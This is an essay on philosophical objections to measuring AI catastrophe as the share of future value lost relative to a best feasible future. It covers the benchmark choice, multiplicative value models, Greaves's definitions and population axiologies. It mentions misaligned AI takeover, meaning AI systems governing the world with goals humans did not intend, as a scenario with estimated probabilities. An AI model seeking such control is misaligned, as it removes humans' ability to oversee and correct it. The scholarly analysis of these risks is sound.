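# Objections to measuring AI catastrophe by the share of future value lost

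## What the measure is and why it was proposed

The share of future value lost is a proposed measure of how badly the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence could turn out. It compares the future that humanity can expect with a very good future it could have reached, and gives the shortfall as a percentage. The more familiar figure is P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for thinking in shares of value. MacAskill, a philosopher, writes about the long-term future in general, but his two standing examples of a future worth roughly nothing are extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI (systems with goals that humans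 did not intend).

### One number for several outcomes

People who quote a P(doom) may be estimating the probability of different outcomes. One is that everyone dies. Another is that AI systems take control but leave humans alive, perhaps in tolerable comfort. A third is that humans stay in charge but build a future far less valuable than it could have been.

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published his own guesses, with separate probabilities for dying and for having a bad future. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the first powerful AI at 20%, where "powerful" means able to make human labour obsolete. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems govern the world and humans have failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those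 ten years. This last figure adds the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments during a period of very fast change. Christiano asked readers to treat all of these numbers as having half a significant figure. Any of the three headline numbers could be reported as his P(doom), though the largest is more than twice the smallest.

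Sharper wording would fix only part of this, because a probability doesn't measure how much worse one bad outcome is than another. Christiano himself thought a takeover would be pretty bad in expectation, but not necessarily terrible. Suppose two people both put P(doom) at 46%. The first thinks all of those outcomes would be worthless, while the second expects them to keep, on average, half the value of a good future. If both count the remaining 54% as perfect, the first expects to lose 46% of the future's value and the second 23%. Neither has any reason to assume the 54% would be perfect, but P(doom) doesn't count futures that are merely disappointing. One reader of a 2021 survey of AI risk researchers raised the same difficulty and suggested asking respondents what fraction of the future's value they expected to be lost.

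### Catastrophe as lost potential

The idea that a catastrophe consists in lost value, and not only in deaths, is older than the measure. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. Extinction is the first of his four classes. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently. Stagnation and flawed realization need not involve any early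 deaths, yet Bostrom regards the possible losses as comparable to those of extinction.

Bostrom's reason is that even if everyone died, most of the loss would lie in the future. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Bostrom adds a rough estimate that a billion people at a time over a billion years comes to at least 10^16 lives of normal length, not counting any who might live in space.

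The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly than Bostrom does, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the two definitions and considers them essentially equivalent, since extinction would destroy humanity's potential and Ord therefore doesn't need to mention it separately. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes the loss as getting stuck in a bad set of futures, which might be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia where civilisation is intact but there is little or no value.

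Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, means expected value: the average value of all the ways things could go, each weighted by its probability. She rejects defining it as the value of the best future that remains possible. Her counterexample is a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing and that will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so that definition wrongly implies that humanity has lost nothing, even though the dictatorship has shifted most of the probability from much better futures to much worse ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already suggested defining existential risk in terms of expected value.

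Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the threshold, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable because the concept is vague about how large the fraction must be. The cut-off seems optional, however, because someone who can say whether an event destroys more than half of the future's value must have some idea of how much it destroys, and could give that figure instead.

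### The formula and its units

Written out, the measure is:

share of future value lost = 1 − E[V] / V∗

E[V] is the expected value of the future, and V∗ is the value of a benchmark future. The usual scale for these values comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), the second essay of the series. Its benchmark is a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so there is only a one in ten thousand chance of a better one. The essay gives this future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. With V∗ = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − E[V].

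In a hypothetical case, there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 60% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 30% chance of a future worth 0.7. The expected value is 0 + 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.33, so the share lost is 67%, compared with a 10% probability of extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how good one future is relative to another. On their definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first future and near-term extinction is better than the certainty of the second. The same method gives a value to every future between extinction, which is worth 0, and the best feasible future, which is worth 1. To find the value of a future A, we compare the certainty of A with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of the gamble is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p. The gamble is better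 than A when p is close to 1 and worse when p is close to 0. At some p in between, the two are equally good, and that p is the value of A. A future worth 0.2 is therefore as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of the best feasible future and an 80% chance of extinction.

The mathematics behind this is the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It requires that a moral view can rank any two prospects (completeness), that the rankings do not run in circles (transitivity), that some mixture of a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as any given prospect in between (continuity), and that mixing two prospects with the same third one never reverses their order (independence). A view that meets all four conditions has a value function, which is unique once someone chooses a zero and a unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.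 Not every moral view meets these conditions, and people may dispute whether attitudes to gambles are a good guide to value.

Two thresholds recur in the essays. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to crossing either threshold, so going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%.

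To make the scale concrete, they place on it a future they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything they want as long as they do not harm others, and they are free from unnecessary suffering. They can join a wide range of groups and cultures. Science and technology keep advancing without endangering the world. Collaboration and bargaining have replaced war and conflict. People have stopped and reversed environmental destruction, so the Earth is an unspoilt natural paradise. Nonhuman animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

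By the definition above, common-sense utopia is worth more than half of the best feasible future if getting it for certain is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Many people would refuse the toss without much thought, which implies that they consider common-sense utopia at least mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that it falls well short. They acknowledge that, if they are right, a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is preferable to the guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. They also say that, with value defined this way, their view is not intuitively obvious to them.

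### Surviving and Flourishing

To put a figure on E[V] somebody has to average over every way the future could go, which nobody can do directly. MacAskill's shortcut is to split the task in two. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, derives the split from an identity:

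E[V] = P(survival) × E[V | survival] + P(no survival) × E[V | no survival]

If the futures that count as "no survival" are worth almost nothing, the second product is close to zero and can be dropped, leaving Surviving multiplied by Flourishing.

Forethought defines a failure of "Survival" as an event by 2100 that makes it almost certain the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero, whether or not anyone is alive. A threshold of exactly zero would be awkward. A world under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing, so most existing work against AI takeover would fall under Flourishing instead.

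In MacAskill's illustration, which uses numbers close to his own views, Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the share lost is 92%. A measure based only on survival would give 20%, the chance of not surviving. The other 72 percentage points come from the 80% chance of surviving into a future that falls 90% short.

The split also makes it possible to compare improvements. Removing every risk to survival would raise the expected value from 0.08 to 0.10. With those risks unchanged, raising Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125 would have the same effect, and doubling it to 0.2 would raise the expected value to 0.16. Raising Flourishing to 1 would add 0.72, which is 36 times the 0.02 gained by removing every risk to survival.

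That ratio depends heavily on the starting point. The table below uses four pairs of values from Forethought and MacAskill, and the middle columns show the formula applied to them.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Share of value lost | Loss counting survival only | Gain from perfect Flourishing, as a multiple of the gain from perfect Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 67.5% | 35% | 1.9 |
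| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 92% | 20% | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 95.25% | 5% | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99.01% | 1% | 9,801 |

The two measures rank these four situations in opposite orders. From top to bottom, the risk to survival falls from 35% to 1%, while the share of value lost rises from two-thirds to nearly all. Someone who believed the last row would have a P(doom) of at most 1% but would still expect humanity to miss 99% of what it could achieve.

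In using the simple product, Forethought assumes that nobody can now affect the chance of surviving the centuries after this one, and divides that chance out. This does not change how two actions compare, since it rescales both by the same factor, but it understates the share of value lost if later survival is uncertain. If surviving this century gave humanity only an even chance of lasting through the very long period after it, the expected value in MacAskill's illustration would be about 0.04 instead of 0.08, and the share lost would be 96% instead of 92%.

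The two factors may also be correlated. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% and 20%, the same as in the illustration. But an averted catastrophe is 19 times more likely to have threatened the badly run world, so Flourishing in the futures saved averages only 1.9%. Removing all the risk therefore adds about 0.004 to expected value instead of 0.02. Forethought thinks the correlation is more likely to run in this direction, but accepts that it could run the other way in some circumstances.

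These figures do not show where effort would do the most good, because a large shortfall may be hard to reduce. MacAskill considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that improving Flourishing and improving Surviving deserve roughly comparable priority.

Greaves's definition compares a loss with the value that humanity can currently expect, whereas the share of future value lost compares it with the best feasible future. If the best feasible future has a value of 1, an event that cuts expected value from 0.08 to 0.04 removes half of what humanity could expect. That makes it an existential catastrophe on the more lenient of Greaves's two thresholds, or at least a borderline case. But the share of future value lost rises only from 92% to 96%. Most of the initial 92% is due to the high benchmark rather than to anything having gone wrong.

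The objections concern five aspects of the measure: the benchmark, the value function that assigns numbers to futures, the choice of extinction as the zero point, the use of the result in decisions, and its use in public.

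## How the choice of benchmark makes most futures count as catastrophes

In MacAskill's illustration, removing every risk of extinction and AI takeover would cut the expected share of future value lost only from 92% to 90%. Anyone who tracks P(doom) would call removing those risks a complete success.

The word "catastrophe" is useful because it separates a few outcomes from all the others, and the objection is that this benchmark largely removes that distinction. If a future has to rival the best in ten thousand to avoid a large loss, then extinction, a global dictatorship and a peaceful civilisation with one mistaken belief about ethics may all lose more than 90% of future value. When almost every future counts as a catastrophe of similar size, the measure gives people no reason to worry about one more than another.

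Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed an early form of the problem in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. They read it as comparing humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so that missing a piece of very good fortune counts as a catastrophe. They call such good fortune an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future, and their example is the origin of life on Earth. If life could have arisen on some other planet but did not, Bostrom's definition seems to imply a catastrophe lasting billions of years, even though nothing happened. They thought it clearer to say that a eucatastrophe had failed to occur.

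How much this matters depends on how rare the very good futures are, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that they are extremely rare.

### Why one mistake might cost so much

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by pointing out that, since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies that practised some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social rank. Often these wrongs weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present world contains a moral catastrophe too, and that people with very different values can agree on this while disagreeing about what it is. For an environmentalist it is the destruction of ecosystems, for a socialist it is extreme inequality, and for an opponent of abortion it is more than 70 million abortions a year. Their own main example is animal farming, which they think may cause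 enough suffering to outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Each of these critics thinks that a single flaw has deprived the world of a large part of the value it could have had, but none has to believe that the world is worse than extinction.

More wealth and freedom might not remove such flaws. Even a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people leaves large questions open, such as how to treat digital minds, which may come to far outnumber biological ones. If people own digital minds and use them like any other software, most minds could have much worse lives than they might have had. If digital minds instead receive full rights, including the vote, they could soon form the majority and control society. On a view that gives special importance to human values, that might mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

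Theories of wellbeing would also conflict more in practice. At present, money, health and education help people on nearly any theory. A civilisation that can design new kinds of beings could fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would see this as an almost total loss, while someone who values only conscious experience would think the same of a future full of striving and achievement, because the machines would have made better use of the resources. People could also disagree about how to divide up other star systems, how much diversity there should be among lives, how heavily to discount later generations, and whether to lock in values before reflecting on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would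 accept as great, and that people living with a wrong answer might be perfectly content. They don't claim to know the right answers.

The list is long partly because it combines the concerns of people with many different moral views. No single view has to include every item. Someone who values only experience, for example, would see no loss if society went wrong about friendship or beauty. But even a few possible failures can make near-best futures rare, if failing in one respect greatly reduces the value of getting the others right.

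### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may behave like the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy and free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. If five factors each score 0.9 out of 1, their product is 0.59. If one of them drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.066, although the average score is still 0.74.

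The essay's toy model generalizes the idea. It draws a number between 0 and 1 for each factor, independently and with every value equally likely, and multiplies the numbers together. With five factors, the average future is worth (1/2)⁵, or about 0.031. The essay here takes the best feasible future to be the one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48, although its formal definition uses the more demanding 99.99th. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034.

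To find how many futures lose more than a given share, we need the probability that the product falls below some value x. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Minus the logarithm of each factor follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the sum of five of these follows a gamma distribution, which gives

F(x) = x (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x.

Half the value of the best future is about 0.239, which makes L 1.43, the bracket 4.12 and F about 0.98, so 98% of these futures lose more than half of the best value. A tenth of the best is about 0.048, which makes L 3.04, the bracket 16.9 and F about 0.81, so 81% lose more than nine-tenths. With the stricter 99.99th percentile as the benchmark, the best future is worth about 0.64 and the two shares rise to 99% and 86%.

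The table shows how these results change with the number of factors and the way they combine. "Best" means the 99.9th percentile in each row. The last two columns give losses relative to the average future instead of the best one.

| Model | Average value | Lose over half of best | Lose over nine-tenths of best | Lose over half of average | Lose over nine-tenths of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
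| One factor | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Three factors, multiplied | 0.125 | 94% | 55% | 48% | 19% |
| Five factors, multiplied | 0.031 | 98% | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Five factors, averaged | 0.5 | 31% | 0.01% | 3% | under 0.01% |

Most of the effect comes from multiplying the five scores. If we average them instead, 31% of futures still lose more than half of the best value, but only about one in 8,000 loses more than nine-tenths. So whether nearly every future counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on whether strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another.

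The evidence for multiplication is suggestive at best. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that individual wealth is distributed roughly as multiplication would predict, and that people who do well on every factor behind it end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But wealth is valuable mainly for what it can buy. Their other example, which is closer to the question, is someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing may be nearer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. That seems right, but an average life is far from worthless. The example shows that one serious problem can remove much of a life's value, but the toy model needs it to remove nearly all of the value.

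The assumption that the factors are independent is also questionable, since a wise society might get many things right for the same reason. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the average future is worth 0.167, more than five times as much as before. Even so, 87% of futures lose more than half of the best value and 63% lose more than nine-tenths. Correlation makes the future much better on average without making mostly-great futures common. (The model also has no negative scores, although some futures could be worse than extinction.)

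Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a psychological explanation of why great futures nevertheless seem easy to reach. People often believe that one more improvement would make their lives almost perfect, then find something else missing once they get it. But getting used to good things could just as easily lead people to underrate a world that is already superb, so the explanation gives limited support to a demanding benchmark.

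### Starting from what humanity can expect

An obvious remedy is to choose a lower benchmark. Greaves measures losses from the current expected value of humanity's future. In one version of her definition, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α (E[V] − E[V | X]).

The left side is the amount by which expected value falls once we take C as given. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, so the bracket on the right is everything humanity currently stands to lose. C counts as a catastrophe if more than a fraction α of this is lost, and she suggests setting α at 90% or 50%. Both sides are differences in value, so the definition doesn't depend on where we put the zero of the scale. If extinction is worth 0, the condition simplifies to E[V | C] < (1 − α) E[V]. With α at 90%, C is a catastrophe if it leaves less than a tenth of the value humanity could expect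 before.

To apply this to the toy model, we treat the arrival of a particular future as the event. The average future is worth 0.031, so a future counts as a catastrophe at the 90% threshold if it is worth less than about 0.003, and at the 50% threshold if it is worth less than about 0.016. By the same formula as before, 32% of futures fall below the first value and 60% fall below the second. Most futures are therefore still catastrophes at the 50% threshold, even though the new benchmark is only about a fifteenth of the old one.

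The distribution is so skewed that the average value is far higher than the value of a typical future. The best tenth of futures account for 54% of the expected value, and 73% of futures fall below the average. The median future is worth 0.009, a loss of 70% relative to the average. Similarly, most lottery tickets are worth less than the average payout because a few are worth so much more, but nobody calls every losing ticket a disaster. When much of humanity's expected value comes from a small chance of a wonderful future, the most likely outcome falls far short of that expectation.

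Greaves has a partial answer, because her definition concerns events. She thinks it natural, though not obligatory, to use "event" fairly strictly, so that founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth would be an event but never founding one would not. On this reading, a future could be disappointing without containing an existential catastrophe. Expected value might fall from 0.031 to 0.003 in many small steps, each removing less than a tenth of what remains. This keeps the word "catastrophe" for something recognisable, but the gradual decline loses just as much value as a sudden one would.

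Measuring from current expectations also has a drawback, because a disaster stops counting as one when it is almost certain. Suppose a future after a takeover by misaligned AI would be worth 0.005 and any other future 0.1. If the chance of takeover is 10%, the expected value is about 0.09, and a takeover would destroy 94% of it. If the chance is 95%, the expected value is just under 0.01, and the same takeover would destroy only 49%. It would no longer be an existential catastrophe on either threshold, although the world it produces is the same. Greaves herself says that when a bad outcome is close to certain, it is more or less the status quo, and escaping it would be a eucatastrophe.

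A benchmark of remaining expected value also falls as things get worse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping, and then the loss of even that chance. They count two existential catastrophes, because each removes most of the expected value that was left. If expected value falls from 0.08 to 0.008 and then to 0.0008, both steps are losses of 90%, though the first destroys ten times as much. Measured against the best feasible future, the first step adds 7.2 percentage points to the share lost and the second adds 0.72. This fixed benchmark is better for comparing the sizes of losses.

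Greaves also considers a benchmark that Ord had discussed, the value humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible from now on. She rejects it on the grounds that many of the outcomes people fear are frightening because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. A permanent dictatorship, for example, would not count as a loss if we assumed that everyone, including the dictators, would act as well as possible.

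### How much of the loss is due to AI

None of these figures measures how much of a loss AI would cause. Suppose the future's expected value is 0.05 without advanced AI and 0.08 with it. AI then raises expected value by 60%, yet the share of future value lost is 92%, and someone who reads this as the loss caused by AI will wrongly conclude that AI is disastrous. If the expected value without AI were 0.20 instead, AI would lower it by 60%, and the share lost would still be 92%.

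Attributing a gain or loss to AI therefore also requires the expected value of the future without advanced AI. In the first case the difference is a gain of 0.03, and in the second it is a loss of 0.12. The comparison also has to specify why advanced AI is absent, because a permanent ban would lead to a different future from a twenty-year delay, and AI could look harmful compared with one and beneficial compared with the other.

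Greaves uses a case she calls Secret lock-in to show that it matters how we get from one number to the other. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner core knows that powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent. If the rest of humanity finds this out, is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

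The inequality above uses conditioning, which means revising all probabilities as one would on learning that the event had happened. Suppose a dictatorship has taken over, and people put the chance that it is permanent at 10%. If the future is worth nothing under a permanent dictatorship and 0.05 otherwise, its expected value is 0.045. Learning that the dictatorship is permanent lowers that almost to zero, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, even though the damage was done earlier, when the dictatorship took over.

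Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which counts only the event's effects. Finding evidence of a lock-in can't cause a lock-in, so its probability stays at 10% and expected value stays at 0.045. This means imagining many worlds in which the evidence exists but is misleading. The same issue arises in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which a choice can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Greaves doesn't think that conditioning would be a serious mistake in Secret lock-in, since it wouldn't lead anyone to spend resources badly. Nobody could make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

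The mistake could be more serious with AI. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well coordinated, with a future worth 0.15, or badly coordinated, with a future worth 0.03. Advanced AI arrives early in 20% of well-coordinated worlds and 80% of badly coordinated ones, because rival developers race each other in the latter. Suppose also that the date of arrival doesn't affect how things turn out. Expected value is 0.09 overall but 0.054 given early arrival, which is 40% lower. The gap exists only because early arrival is a sign of bad coordination, so delaying AI without improving coordination would achieve nothing. A forecaster who estimates how good the future will be "given early AI" may well mistake this gap for the effect of early arrival.

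Conditioning also fails when people already know about the event. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that became permanent in 2010 and that everyone has known about since. Conditioning on it in 2023 doesn't lower expected value, because expectations already include it. She suggests that an event can be a catastrophe relative to one time and not another, so this one was a catastrophe relative to the evidence available before it happened. Similarly, if someone is already nearly certain that advanced AI is coming, conditioning on its arrival would barely change the value they expect, however much harm AI was going to do.

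Another solution is to use objective chances, in the everyday sense in which President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. An existential catastrophe would then be a large fall in expected value as these chances changed, whether or not anyone noticed. Greaves thinks this handles Secret lock-in well, since the fall happens when the regime becomes permanent. But these chances depend on the level at which we describe the world, and it isn't clear which level is right, so she leans towards probabilities based on evidence.

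Defining catastrophe by actual results would not settle the matter either. Greaves considers such a definition and notes that helping somebody cross the road would be an existential catastrophe if it affected which people were later born and, through them, led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. She finds this a little strange, though not obviously wrong. Once AI has transformed the world, it will be among the causes of nearly every later event, so a test based on results alone would attribute to AI shortfalls that nobody could have connected with it.

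So the share of future value lost can describe humanity's prospects in a world with AI, but it can't measure AI catastrophe without a comparison that shows how much of the loss AI caused. This part of the objection applies whichever benchmark we choose.

### Reporting the scale without the label

Defenders can reply that the measure works without the word "catastrophe". Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to the 50% line, and the finding that 98% of toy futures fall below it reflects where the line is. The underlying numbers still separate a future worth 0.001 from one worth 0.05 or 0.2, so it is false that they distinguish nothing.

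Reporting a future's value as the share lost can make large differences look small. A future that achieves 5% of the possible value is five times as good as one that achieves 1%, but the shares lost are 95% and 99%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) recounts that MacAskill, in his book *What We Owe The Future*, expected a surviving humanity to achieve, on average, under 1% of the value open to it. He later moved close to 10% and then settled on 5–10%. He now expects the future to be at least five times as good as he once did, but the share lost has only fallen from over 99% to 90–95%. Reporting the share of value that humanity can expect to achieve would show the change much more clearly.

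Fractions can also give a misleading impression of what a future would be like. If the best feasible future is vast enough, a world that scores 0.00001 could be free of poverty, war and cruelty and much happier than any society so far, even though its score makes it sound barren. The possibility of something better would not make the good things in it any less real. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many futures far below eutopia would be wonderful in absolute terms, so nobody has to call such a world a tragedy for the people who live in it. This also counts against using "catastrophe" for every large loss, because the word implies that something terrible has happened, when the loss may only be that something better did not happen.

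A more ambitious reply is to deny that most futures will fall far short. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, as Forethought points out, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill define how narrow the target is by assuming that efforts to bring about the best outcomes are no more serious than today's. The toy model leaves out such efforts altogether, and its 98% is not a forecast.

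In the toy model, the average future is worth 6.5% of the best. The model can be extended by adding a chance that people deliberately aim at a future as good as the benchmark and reach it. Otherwise, the future is a random draw as before. With a 5% chance of success, expected value rises to 11% of the best. With a 50% chance, it rises to 53%, and only about half of all futures lose more than half of the value. The objection is much weaker if success is that likely.

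Forethought doubts that a near-best future is likely. The simplest route to one would be for most people with power to arrive at the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. People already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may not last once technology allows each group to pursue exactly what it values. Similarly, two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them too alien to act on, and if there are none, little would lead different people to precisely the same view.

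Better advice and greater wealth would not guarantee convergence either. People might choose AI advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do with human advisers. Wealth might make people more generous once they have satisfied their own wants, but Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

Forethought is more hopeful about a route in which only some people come to hold the correct view and then trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But a small group might hold all the power, and if nobody in it had the right values, nobody would trade to promote them. Some groups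 might also threaten to create things that others consider terrible, and even a few of these threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value produced by trade. Two groups that both want as many resources as possible for very specific purposes may also have little to offer each other.

Forethought concludes that these possibilities justify significantly more optimism than the narrow target suggests, but do not make a mostly-great future likely. MacAskill's 5–10% estimate already accounts for them. On that estimate, humanity can expect to lose at least 90% of the best feasible value even if it avoids extinction and AI takeover, so losing a large share of that value doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong with AI.

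## Which theory of value the measure assumes

Estimating how much of the future's value humanity will lose requires first deciding what makes a future valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill value the same future, common-sense utopia, in two ways. If value keeps growing with the resources a civilisation uses well, they give that future 0.0001, as a stand-in for some very small number, so 99.99% of the value is lost. If value has an upper limit that a modest civilisation can approach, they give it 0.8, so 20% is lost.

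Critics can therefore object that a figure such as 92% looks like a forecast about AI but depends mostly on a contested moral theory. They may suspect totalism, because only someone who thinks more happy lives make the world better would need a benchmark the size of the reachable universe. They may also suspect perfectionism, because measuring a civilisation against humanity's "potential" means judging it by the best it could have become rather than by whether its members have good lives. A reader who rejects both theories could mistake a result of those theories for bad news about AI.

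### Two test cases on six scales

A population axiology is a theory that ranks populations as better or worse. The simplest is the Total View. As the philosopher Thornley describes it, we give each life a number for how good it is for the person living it, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad, and add the numbers up. On critical-level views, only welfare above some positive level adds value, and any shortfall subtracts it. Variable-value views combine the total with the average. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, so creating a happy person does not in itself improve the world.

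These theories also need an account of what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only conscious experience. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka value developing human capacities, such as reasoning and pursuing difficult goals. Some perfectionists add up everyone's achievements, while others, in a tradition often traced to Nietzsche, care mainly about the highest ones.

The first test case is a small civilisation of a hundred billion people whose lives are worth 100 units each. The second is a machine universe, where 10^21 "happiness machines" each feel pleasure worth 10 units but achieve nothing. As a benchmark for theories that rank both low, we can add a varied universe of 10^19 people whose lives are as good as those in the small civilisation.

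The table gives extinction a value of 0 and the best of the three futures a value of 1. All rows except the perfectionist ones measure welfare by pleasure. The critical level is 20 units. The variable-value view multiplies average welfare by n/(n + 10 billion), where n is the population, so extra people soon stop making much difference. The person-affecting view counts only people alive today, who fare equally well in all three futures.

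| Theory | Small civilisation | Machine universe | Varied universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.000000001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Critical-level view | 0.00000001 | −12.5 | 1 |
| Variable-value view | 0.91 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Person-affecting view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfectionism, all achievements added up | 0.00000001 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfectionism, highest achievements only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who knew that the small civilisation lay ahead could report a loss of almost 100%, 9% or nothing, depending on their theory of value. The machine universe is the best possible outcome on the total view but far worse than extinction on the critical-level view, because each machine's pleasure falls short of the critical level. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a similar case, a future full of happy digital minds that each run for one task and then shut down. On a critical-level view, that future has negative value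 because each life is so short.

The table also shows that perfectionism, a view about what is valuable, doesn't settle whether to add that value up, as totalism does. A perfectionist who adds up achievements across the universe, as a totalist adds up welfare, will think the small civilisation almost worthless, while one who doesn't may think it as good as anything could be. The machines' top score on the total view also depends on measuring welfare by pleasure.

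### Why most theories set a high bar

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that nearly every plausible theory puts most futures far below the best one, which would make these disagreements matter less. They call a theory fussy if few likely futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and easygoing if many do.

On linear theories, value has no limit and grows roughly in proportion to resources. These theories are additive, which *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* defines as treating the value of a world as a sum of independent contributions. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these theories an ideal society that filled the Milky Way but used no other galaxy would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. The share lost would be 99.999999995%.

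Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources produce far more value than almost any others, so filling the universe would not be enough either. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic attacks worth ten years of life. They doubt that either man would have made the trade. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence, because intensity is not the same as value and a factor of two is much smaller than the margin the claim requires. The argument from scale does not depend on this claim.

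An obvious way to avoid such extreme results is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose the value of the whole universe is x/(1 + x), where x is the amount of good in it, so that value approaches 1 but never reaches it. If alien civilisations already account for x = 1 and humanity can add at most 0.001, then adding half of that achieves 50.01% of the value humanity could have contributed. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the theory is about as fussy as a linear one. This result depends on there being a great deal of value elsewhere, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider very likely because the observable universe seems to be a tiny part of the whole. If humanity were alone, its own resources might be enough to approach the limit, and the theory could be much more easygoing about scale.

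Another option is to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Here x is only the good that humanity adds. If humanity could add 100 with all its resources, then a hundredth of them would give x = 1 and a value of 0.5, more than half of the maximum of 0.99. Because such a theory ignores the rest of the universe, it can violate stochastic dominance. It can rank one option above a second even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

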